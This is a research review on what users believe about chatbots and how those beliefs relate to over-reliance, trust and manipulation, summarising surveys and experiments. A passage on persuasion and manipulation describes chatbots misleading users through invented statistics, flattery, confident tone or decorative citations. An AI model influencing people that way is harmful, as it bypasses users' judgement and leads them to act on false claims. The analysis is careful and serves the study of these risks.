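# Users' mental models of chatbots and their vulnerability to manipulation

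## What users believe about chatbots, and how to test whether it matters

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, run on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and write replies one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Many can also search the web, keep a memory of earlier conversations and act on a user's files. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll for Elon University, found that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the week before the survey in May, up from 52% in early 2025.

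People who use a chatbot form some idea of what it is and what it will do. Psychologists call this idea a mental model. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an internal representation of a system, which people build from interacting with the system and from what they already know and expect. They use it to predict how the system will behave and to decide what to do. A mental model can be wrong in most of its details and still be useful, but it can also cause harm. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "gitignore" list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The agent can read them, so the programmer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

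In that case, the belief leads to harm fairly directly. For most of the harms that worry researchers, the connection is less direct and much less certain. Someone who thinks ChatGPT looks up its answers may or may not accept more wrong ones than someone who knows it composes them. Someone who thinks it has feelings may come to need it for comfort, or may simply be polite to it. Each of these is a separate empirical question, and a belief that matters for one harm may be irrelevant to another.

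### Four kinds of belief

Some beliefs are about how the system works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier research on recommender systems between functional and structural models. A functional model is knowledge of how to use a system and what it does, for example that a chatbot will summarise a document or can continue from an earlier question. A structural model adds knowledge of how the system produces its output. A person with a good structural model of an LLM knows that it writes a likely continuation of the conversation, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

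The hope that structural knowledge protects people comes largely from research on dangerous machinery. Drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it in unsafe situations than drivers who know only which buttons to press. Rismani and colleagues cite this result but give reasons why it may not apply to a writing assistant, whose failures are subtle and seldom cause severe immediate harm.

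People may also believe that a chatbot can reason, remember, know and plan (attribution of intelligence), or that it can feel, for example, pleasure, fear or hope (attribution of experience). They can easily hold one belief without the other. For example, people can think a chess program plays well without pitying it when it loses.

Beliefs about accuracy concern how often the chatbot's answers are true, in general or on a given topic. Beliefs about interests concern whether it serves the user, the company that runs it, an advertiser, or nobody in particular. A person can be right about one thing and wrong about another. An engineer who can explain next-word prediction may still assume that commercial motives don't influence the chatbot's recommendations, and a user who imagines a person inside the machine looking up the answers may still check every fact.

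Researchers have found that the distinction between functional models (how a system behaves) and structural models (how it works inside) is too narrow to cover how people describe AI. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that drew out people's mental models of AI systems. People in those studies also understood AI by comparing it to familiar things and by likening it to a person.

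### How people think the answers come about

The clearest figures come from a poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?*. Functional knowledge was common, with 86% picking the right description of what chatbots do, which is to write and answer questions with text. Structural knowledge was much rarer. Asked what a chatbot is doing when it replies, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", and only 28% chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, guessing which words should come next from learned patterns. Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% chose a human who writes each answer in the background. Asked how the systems learn to write, 39% knew that they process huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down the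 rules.

Using chatbots does not appear to reliably correct these ideas. Frequent users did better on the question about learning, but among regular users only 27% chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database. About as many users (49%) as non-users (52%) understood "hallucination", the usual word for a model making things up. That gap is too small to interpret in a poll with a margin of error of 3.2 points, but the result gives no sign that use teaches people about the problem.

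Mishra suspects that picturing a chatbot as a database leads people to trust its output too much. This is reasonable, but the poll cannot confirm it because it did not record whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. Picturing a database could also make people more careful, since they might think of old entries and check the date.

It is also hard to call those 45% simply mistaken, because many chatbots now do look things up and search engines now write answers. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students most often pictured Copilot as a search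 engine that runs a query and condenses the results. The researchers call this surprisingly close to the truth, since Copilot does base its replies on a Bing search. But the model composes new text from what it finds, and it can misstate a source or attach the wrong one. The harmful error may therefore be believing that the reply faithfully repeats the search results, rather than believing that there was a search.

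The students shared this general picture but differed on the details. Nearly all of them thought that Copilot chose its information by popularity, but one took that to mean the top results of a search engine, another the pages with the most clicks, a third the statement most often repeated across sources, and a fourth good ratings from earlier users. Their advice on phrasing a request conflicted too. Some wrote long prompts because they expected more detail in return, and others wrote short ones because they thought details would get lost in a long prompt. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording. Many also believed that Copilot would give the same answer to a repeated question as long as the sources had not changed, but an LLM's answer can vary even then. A user who does not know this would see no point in asking twice, and so would miss an easy warning sign.

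Researchers call such home-made explanations folk theories. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how laypeople form them. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and reasoned by analogy with familiar objects. The Copilot users got their ideas from similar sources, namely trial and error, friends and social media. None of them mentioned guidance from the company, and none asked Copilot how it had produced a reply.

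Some users have no theory at all. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants with and without technical training admitted that they had no clear idea how a chatbot's memory works. One thought the feature was a way to upload documents. This is a reason to be less confident in the polls, because a multiple-choice question can record a guess as a belief. Some of the 45% who chose the database had perhaps never considered the matter before being asked.

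### What kind of mind

Users have treated chatbots as people for about as long as chatbots have existed. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, used simple rules to imitate talk therapy and dazzled its users. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later called the tendency to see mental faculties in even simple computers the "ELIZA effect". *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) recounts this history. It also reports interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and compares them with millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. Descriptions of AI systems ranged from a passive software tool to a humanlike "digital mind". Technical knowledge evidently does not determine which view a person takes.

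A user's mental model may determine how they respond to a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro about nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science or long experience of LLMs treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. Nonsensical answers thus reinforced a machine-like view of the chatbot among the more knowledgeable users and a human-like view among novices.

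The words people use about chatbots are a poor guide to what they believe, or to whether those beliefs matter. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed weekly chatbot users in the United States and India, who spoke freely of what a chatbot "knows", "thinks" or has "read". For some this was plainly shorthand. Others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and therefore that its answer matched them. CNTI considers the vocabulary itself a mistake because, it says, chatbots do not reason. That is too sweeping for current models, which can work through long problems step by step, but general ability doesn't show that a chatbot has read a particular source carefully.

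People less often attribute experience to AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. It defines subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels, for instance, pleasure or pain. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had such experience was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The median estimates were 25% and 30% for some AI system having it by 2034, and 70% and 60% by 2100. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly overall, although the public gave a higher chance that AI would never have experience (a median of 25%, compared with 10% among researchers).

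The public's mean answer for 2024 was about 16%, three times its median, so a minority must have given high figures. These people matter most for questions of attachment, and the median does not show them. Most of the public also believed that an AI would need experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but there was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. If laypeople reason this way, a chatbot that does a therapist's work convincingly gives them evidence that it feels. This is a prediction from the survey rather than one of its findings, but if it is right, people will attribute more experience to chatbots as the chatbots become more capable, even if they learn nothing new about the technology.

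### How accurate, and on whose side

People are wary of chatbots in general. In a poll that Fortune (2024) reported before that year's US election, only 8% of Americans thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on factual information. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. These figures don't show a trend, because the first measures the whole public's opinion and the second measures users' experience. But both make it hard to argue that people accept wrong answers because they don't know that chatbots make mistakes.

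People also keep using chatbots after getting wrong answers. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered receiving inaccurate information, though few could describe an instance, and they continued using chatbots. They were more patient with chatbots, which they could correct, than with news articles. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. The most common complaints were over-simplification (54%) and outdated information (42%). Interviewees described becoming more cautious after a misleading answer, but some came to trust ChatGPT more as they discovered its advantages.

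A person can believe that chatbots are often wrong and still believe the answer on the screen. In the interviews, people trusted an answer when they saw some sign that it was good, most often a citation. The students in Seymour and colleagues' study took links as evidence of accuracy but mostly didn't open them. One student, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, did open a link and found a site about how to talk to people in distress, because "Sage and Thyme" was the name of a training course. The student was briefly puzzled but still judged the claims correct because they sounded logical. An American in CNTI's study saw no need to check answers, since "you can always double check if you want to".

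Verification means checking an output against another source or one's own reasoning before using it. CNTI's interviewees did this when the stakes were high or when the answer contradicted what they already thought. Checking answers because they contradict the user's beliefs catches surprising errors, but it misses errors that match those beliefs and spends effort on true answers that don't. The choice of second source also matters. Copilot's users proposed checking its replies with a web search, which is where the replies had come from, and the most common method among CNTI's interviewees was to compare two chatbots.

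People know little about whose interests a chatbot serves, and they disagree a good deal about it. Some of the Copilot users suspected, from their experience with search engines and social media, that advertisers could pay for a place among the citations. They were much less worried about links to Microsoft's own pages, which they expected and saw as ordinary business. One of CNTI's interviewees feared covert promotion of products. Others thought that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so could not be biased, or called them "nothing but a library". Many of the Indian interviewees liked chatbots as an escape from biased media, although the models had learned largely from those media. Beliefs about whose interests a chatbot serves are the most likely to affect persuasion, because a listener who sees no vested interest behind a message has less reason to discount it. Polls provide much less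 information about these beliefs than about beliefs on accuracy.

### Measuring whether people accept the right answers

To connect any of these beliefs with wrong answers, one needs a measure of the outcome, and "trust" is a bad one. Suppose that a person receives a series of answers, some right and some wrong, and accepts or rejects each. Three quantities then describe what happened:

over-reliance = P(accept | wrong)

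under-reliance = P(reject | right)

discernment = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that the answer is". Because a person either accepts or rejects each answer, discernment also equals 1 minus over-reliance minus under-reliance. Discernment is 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and 0 for anyone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether high or low.

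Take two users, Ana and Ben, who each put the same 100 questions to a chatbot. It answers 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 15 | 3 |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Over-reliance | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Under-reliance | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Discernment | 0 | 0.75 |

Ana and Ben both accept three-quarters of the chatbot's answers, so they would truthfully give the same reply to a questionnaire asking how often they follow it. But Ana is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, and she accepts five times as many wrong answers as Ben.

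Now suppose a stern warning makes Ana accept only half of the chatbot's answers, right and wrong alike. Her over-reliance falls from 0.75 to 0.50, and a researcher who counted only the wrong answers would report a success. But her under-reliance has doubled to 0.50, because she now uses 40 right answers instead of 60. She is more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so her discernment is still 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on the stakes. Discernment weighs both errors equally, but accepting a wrong drug dose is worse than rejecting a correct train time, so a good study reports both error rates as well as discernment.

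The formulas can only be used if someone knows which answers are wrong. Experimenters therefore often plant the errors, which gives clear results but may make mistakes more frequent or more obvious than in ordinary use. The formulas also do not show why a person accepted an answer. Ben, for example, may have already known the subject. Many advice experiments therefore record participants' own answers first, then count how often they switch to the machine's.

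Checking replies against a second source is one way for users to improve their discernment, but it helps only to the extent that the source doesn't repeat the chatbot's errors. If Ana checked every reply against a source that repeated 60% of the chatbot's errors, and accepted whatever the two agreed on, her over-reliance would still be 0.60. A study that counts how often users check replies, but not how many errors they catch, can therefore overestimate how much checking protects them.

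Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it causes distress or crowds out other relationships. It can't be measured by whether users accept right or wrong answers, so researchers mostly use questionnaires. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of LLM users said they were growing overly dependent on the systems. That figure isn't evidence of emotional attachment, because the question was about getting answers from LLMs instead of thinking for themselves.

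### From a correlation to a cause

If a survey found that people who believe chatbots look up their answers also accept more wrong ones, that correlation would have several possible explanations. The belief may make people careless. Or people who have relied on a chatbot for months, with mostly good results, may have concluded that it looks things up. Or something else may cause both the belief and the acceptance of wrong answers.

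That last possibility could produce a large gap in a survey. Suppose a survey covers 100 hurried users, who accept 70% of wrong answers, and 100 careful users, who accept 30%. Believing that the chatbot looks up its answers in a database has no effect on either rate, but 60 of the hurried users believe it and only 20 of the careful ones do. The 80 believers will then accept 60% of wrong answers on average, and the 120 non-believers about 43%. The survey would show a gap of about 17 percentage points, even though correcting the belief would not change how many wrong answers users accept.

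Following people over time partly helps. If a belief held in January predicts how many chatbot errors people accept in June, among people who accepted equally many in January, then accepting errors did not simply create the belief. But being in a hurry could still cause both. The prediction can still identify who is at risk, even when changing the belief would not lower the risk.

To show that a belief about chatbots causes a behavior, researchers have to change the belief themselves. They randomly assign people to different descriptions of a chatbot and compare what the groups do. Random assignment means that the groups otherwise differ only by chance in traits such as how hurried or educated their members are. For example, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) used videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Rismani and colleagues showed some people a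 video on how to operate a writing assistant and others a video that also explained how it worked.

Even a good experiment of this type leaves some room for doubt. If the outcome does not change, researchers need to check whether the video changed the belief, because if it didn't, the experiment has not tested the belief's effect. If both change, the belief may be the mediator, meaning the intermediate step through which the video had its effect. But a clear explanation of how a chatbot works might also make viewers feel competent, and that feeling could have changed the outcome instead. Researchers randomly assign the video, not the belief, so they need further evidence to show that the belief was responsible. Separately, some trait may act as a moderator, making the effect larger or smaller. For example, an explanation might help novices more than experts, who may find it boring.

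*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) observes that studies can map the structure of people's mental models, activate a model, or evaluate its content, and that activating a model helps to establish its effects on behaviour. Most of the research so far is at an earlier stage. The interviews and polls above map mental models, though such studies sometimes make causal claims as well. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive manipulative design in chatbots, describes people's folk theories as mediating their susceptibility to it, but participants' own explanations of what happened to them cannot establish that causal effect.

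Measurement adds to the uncertainty. Sanchez and colleagues report that researchers measure mental models through interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting, and that each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is. A person may pass a comprehension test on next-word prediction but still treat a chatbot's answers as if it had looked them up. When two studies disagree about whether a belief predicts harm, they may not have measured the same belief. Users' mental models may also have changed in the meantime, since people revise them as they use the system.

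### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a change in belief, attitude or action that a message causes, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. A chatbot that uses good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief persuades without manipulating. If it instead invents statistics, or flatters the person until they stop thinking about the question, it manipulates them, even though the conclusion is true.

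Zhan and colleagues distinguish deliberate deception from what the media scholar Simone Natale calls "banal" deception. In deliberate deception, the deceiver wants to plant a belief it holds to be false and has some further goal in doing so. Banal deception requires no goal on the machine's part. People acquire false beliefs because the setting encourages mental shortcuts, and designers can arrange the setting so that it does. Zhan and colleagues count over-simplified and outdated answers as banal deception, which is a very broad use of the word "deception". An old timetable misleads, but it is more natural to call it an error than an act of influence. On the definition above, a misleading answer counts as manipulation only when the misleading feature is how the influence works, as when a confident tone or a decorative citation gets people to accept a claim they would otherwise have questioned.

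Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* read flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them, and others did not. Their interpretation affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of LLM users said they had felt manipulated. The share who were actually manipulated could be higher, because successful manipulation often goes unnoticed, or lower, because people may use the word for an answer that was merely pushy or wrong.

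Most studies of chatbots measure persuasion (how far people's attitudes move after a conversation) or over-reliance (how many wrong answers people accept). Both can involve manipulation in this sense, but measuring them doesn't show whether it occurred. In a direct test, the chatbot would argue for the same claim with two groups, using honest arguments with one and misleading arguments with the other. Researchers would then tell participants how the chatbot had influenced them and record who wanted to return to their earlier view.

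## Believing a chatbot is intelligent or conscious, and following its advice

Many researchers worry that people who see a mind in a chatbot will defer to it too much. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that ascribing mental states and cognitive abilities to AI could lead people to rely too heavily on its advice and emotional support. These two beliefs may have quite different effects. Someone who thinks a chatbot knows a lot has an obvious reason to trust it on facts, but thinking that it feels pleasure or fear gives no such reason.

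### A quiz on country populations

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured the two beliefs separately. In July and August 2024 they recruited 500 US adults and analysed data from 410; most of those excluded had failed attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice labelled "ChatGPT's choice" and could change or keep their answer. The advice actually came from the answers of people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

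Either before or after the quiz, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. They also rated its capacity for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and hope. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 57% of participants chose a number above 1, allowing at least some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious. But half of all participants chose 6 or less, which suggests that few strongly believed it.

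Colombatto and colleagues measured advice-taking as how often participants switched to the advice when it conflicted with their own answer. This measure had a weak negative correlation with the consciousness ratings (r = −0.10), with each accounting for 1% of the variation in the other. Even this correlation is doubtful. The researchers added participants beyond the planned 200 because early results were inconclusive, which makes the usual significance test less reliable. Their Bayesian analysis did not favour a negative correlation over none, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one. The data were about 50 times more likely if the true correlation was zero than if it was positive.

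The 20 mental states gave a clearer result. Attributed intelligence predicted more switching, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale. Attributed experience, meaning the capacity to feel, weakly predicted less switching. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, but did not ask participants about this. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to credit it with both more intelligence and more feeling, so the two opposite effects may have cancelled out, which would explain why consciousness made so little difference.

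### Why following the advice did not help

Participants got 62.7% of the questions right before seeing the advice and 63.1% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice was 62.5% accurate, so it was no better than the participants' own answers.

Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The published averages imply about 386 disagreements per 1,000 questions, with the advice right in about 192 and the participant right in about 194. Participants switched their answer in 58% of disagreements but gained only about 4 correct answers per 1,000 questions, so they must have switched to about 114 right answers and 110 wrong ones. By this estimate, they accepted just under 60% of the right advice that contradicted them and 57% of the wrong advice, so their discernment in these cases was close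 to zero.

The correlation between attributed intelligence and switching does not show that the belief leads to over-reliance, because it combines switches to right and wrong answers. In this quiz, someone who always switched would have scored about 62.5%, and someone who never switched about 62.7%, so a high opinion of ChatGPT barely lowered participants' scores. If the advice had been 95% accurate, always switching would have raised the score to 95%, and a high opinion would have helped. Whether the belief does harm depends on how good the advice is and whether believers can still spot bad advice.

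Participants had little opportunity to learn how good the advice was, because they got feedback only on the attention checks, not on their answers. They switched in 57% of conflicts in the first half of the quiz and 60% in the second, and those who received more accurate advice did not take more of it. Their failure to adjust is therefore weak evidence of what people do when they find out that a chatbot was wrong.

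*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring over-reliance. In its second experiment, 604 people answered eight obscure questions, such as whether everyone is born with fingerprints, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. This gives a discernment score (the first rate minus the second) of −0.09, though the difference could be due to chance.

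People who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs, such as reasoning and remembering, agreed with Theta more often. Agreement was about 3 percentage points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale. Attributing emotional capacities to LLMs did not predict agreement. This matches the country quiz's result on intelligence, which came from a different task a year earlier. Since participants were no more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones, the extra agreement probably included extra errors. However, the analysis pooled right and wrong answers, so it does not show this directly.

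Chen and colleagues also tried to change these beliefs by showing some participants a video that presented LLMs as companions before the questions. The video raised participants' ratings of LLMs' cognitive and emotional capacities, but it did not noticeably change how often they agreed with Theta (77%, compared with 76% among people who saw no video). The experiment was too small to show that the belief has no effect on behaviour. In the first experiment, the video had raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point. If each point corresponds to 3 percentage points of agreement, the expected effect is about 1.5 percentage points, while the margin of error for each group was around 5.

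Using a chatbot can also affect what people believe about it. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered Theta's questions before rating LLMs gave them lower cognitive ratings (5.4 out of 7) than those who rated them first (5.8). In the country quiz, the order made no clear difference.

### Saying one trusts a chatbot and acting on it

The participants in the country quiz also said how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice. Those who gave it higher consciousness ratings reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. Reported trust did correlate with switching, at 0.41 for general trust and 0.58 for trust on this particular task.

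These findings are compatible because people can say they trust ChatGPT for different reasons. One person may mean that it is usually right, while another may mean that it seems friendly and well-intentioned. Only the first has a reason to change an answer from Colombia to Germany on its advice. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who pick high numbers on one questionnaire scale often pick high numbers on the next.

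Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, found a similar gap while studying how a chatbot's dialect affects its users. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, who watched short videos and answered hard questions about small details in them. For each question, participants could use an AI agent's response or work out the answer themselves. Their general tendency to see human traits in non-human things, measured by questionnaire, had almost no correlation with using the agent's responses (−0.04 to 0.02). It correlated somewhat more with stated trust (0.03 to 0.15) and with the feeling of being in the presence of a social being (0.13 to 0.20). Stated trust predicted use of the responses, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.39.

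This is weaker evidence about chatbots than the country quiz, because it concerns a general tendency to see human traits in things rather than beliefs about this agent. The agent's suggestions in the sample questions also broke off before giving an answer ("I would say it's..."). Participants were deciding whether to hand over the question, so their choices can't show whether they would have accepted a wrong answer.

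It is also unclear whether seeing a mind in a chatbot even makes people say they trust it more. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched a video presenting LLMs as companions attributed more mental capacities to LLMs but reported less trust in their output than people who watched a video presenting them as tools (4.3 compared with 4.8 out of 7).

People may also rely on a chatbot for reasons other than trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that trust affects people's intention to rely on a system, but their decision also depends on whether they want to save time, reduce work or avoid risk. For example, a tired person may copy an answer that they don't trust much.

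### Warmth and competence

Chatbot companies can make a chatbot friendlier without making it more accurate, so it matters which of the two leads people to trust it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people with an average age of 21 each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling or, here, appearing to share it) in the same way. After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

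| Raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | no clear effect |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Affective empathy | no clear effect | +0.5 |

The chatbot's competence had by far the largest effect on trust but no clear effect on how human it seemed. Affective empathy made it seem more human but not more trustworthy. This fits the results of the country quiz, in which people who thought the chatbot was more intelligent followed its advice more, but people who thought it was more capable of feeling did not.

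The smaller effects of warmth and cognitive empathy on trust may also come from an impression of competence. Participants rated the warmest version about 0.4 points more competent than the coldest, and the version with the most cognitive empathy about 0.8 points more competent than the one with the least. Affective empathy, which did not increase trust, had no clear effect on perceived competence either. Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether perceived competence mediated the effects on trust, but this pattern suggests that it did. If so, a friendly manner can mislead people about a chatbot's accuracy, though much less than a display of competence does.

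Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Commercial chatbots are already polite and fluent, so making them warmer may add little trust. The study recorded only ratings, and participants did not have to follow or reject any advice. Their greater trust in the more competent version was reasonable, because the researchers had instructed that version to be more capable.

### Judging a chatbot by a few answers

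People cannot test a chatbot on everything, so they judge its ability from the answers they have seen. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these inferences on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that did change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements in total.

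They argue that a model's accuracy in use depends on which questions people give it:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of uses of the model f that go to question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this. They ask it only arithmetic questions, so its accuracy in use is 100%. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users see it solve the hardest problems and assume it can do all three. If they divide their questions equally among the three, its accuracy in use is 67%, although it can answer every question the first model can and more.

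Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident about the largest models, which then included GPT-4. Those models are now far out of date, so we can't infer from this result how overconfident people are today. But overconfidence remains a problem as long as a model's failures are hard to predict from its successes.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reported laboratory experiments in which people took an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and its successes on tasks that humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. This reasoning works well for judging people, since anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. But an AI can be excellent overall and still fail at something simple, so the same reasoning can lead people to reject a useful system or trust it on a simple task that it gets wrong.

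In a more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that generated diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50% on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but, contrary to expectation, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. A person can think less of an AI's general ability after a silly mistake and still use it for the next diagram if it usually draws diagrams well.

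In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks, ten questions each, in varying order. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, participants said how likely the AI was to get it right, chose whether to let it answer, and then saw the correct answer. The more accurate they believed the AI to be, the more often they let it answer. This is better evidence that expected accuracy leads to reliance than a single survey would be, because participants stated their belief before each choice. However, the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random.

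Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that someone expects the AI to be 70% accurate and holds this view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. They then see ten grammar answers, three of them right. The new estimate should be:

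(10 × 0.7 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 0.5

A person who moves only half as far ends at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%. People who initially overestimate a chatbot can therefore keep relying on it for some time after they have seen enough errors to be wary. The same slowness makes people who initially underestimate it miss good answers.

Opinions also carried over from one task to the next. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict for real chatbots. A model that is bad at one thing is more likely to be bad at others, so someone who has watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. In this experiment, carrying opinions over misled people because the researchers had made accuracy very different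 from task to task.

### Advice on personal matters

Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity for emotion may matter more for advice on relationships or mental health, where their quiz could not detect its influence. A person deciding whether to leave a partner may want an adviser who knows what heartbreak is like, but few people would expect a chatbot's feelings to matter when they ask it for the population of Germany.

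Kadambi and colleagues provide a partial test because they randomly assigned participants to discuss biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. In the part of the study that varied warmth and competence, the chatbot seemed more human to people given the two personal topics (4.1 compared with 3.3 out of 7), and they felt closer to it (2.5 compared with 1.7), but they did not trust it more. In the empathy part, people did not trust the chatbot more when it appeared to share their feelings, on average across the four topics.

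Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost trust in the AI and used it less when it gave an answer unlike what they expected a human to say, even though the answer was no less informative than more human-sounding ones. This suggests that users judged the AI by how human its answers sounded. The experiment does not show that users believed the AI had feelings, or that such a belief would have made them follow its advice.

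These results count somewhat against the objection, but they do not settle it. Only 57 people took part in the empathy half of Kadambi and colleagues' study, or about 14 per topic. The researchers assigned the topics and did not record whether participants acted on what the chatbot told them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements because these have no clear standard of correctness. Researchers could get around this by mixing sound advice with advice that almost any professional would call harmful, such as stopping a prescribed drug without telling the doctor. They could then see whether people who attribute feelings to the chatbot accept more of the harmful advice, or more advice of both kinds.

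Believing that a chatbot has feelings could also lead people to follow more of its advice without making any single piece more convincing. Users of companion apps attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT than other people do, and someone who thinks that a chatbot cares may consult it more often. A person who asks for advice every night and follows a tenth of the bad suggestions will follow far more of them in a year than someone who asks once a month and follows half.

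## Knowledge of AI, confidence and the habit of checking answers

A wrong answer does no damage if the user finds the mistake before acting on it, but checking takes time and nobody checks everything. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how much effort the check takes. Knowing more about AI could change how likely a user thinks an error is, and could also make checking easier.

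### When a check is worth the trouble

Suppose a user believes that an answer is right with probability p, would lose L by acting on it if it were wrong, and pays c to check it. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a check always reveals the error in time, the user should check when

(1 − p)L > c

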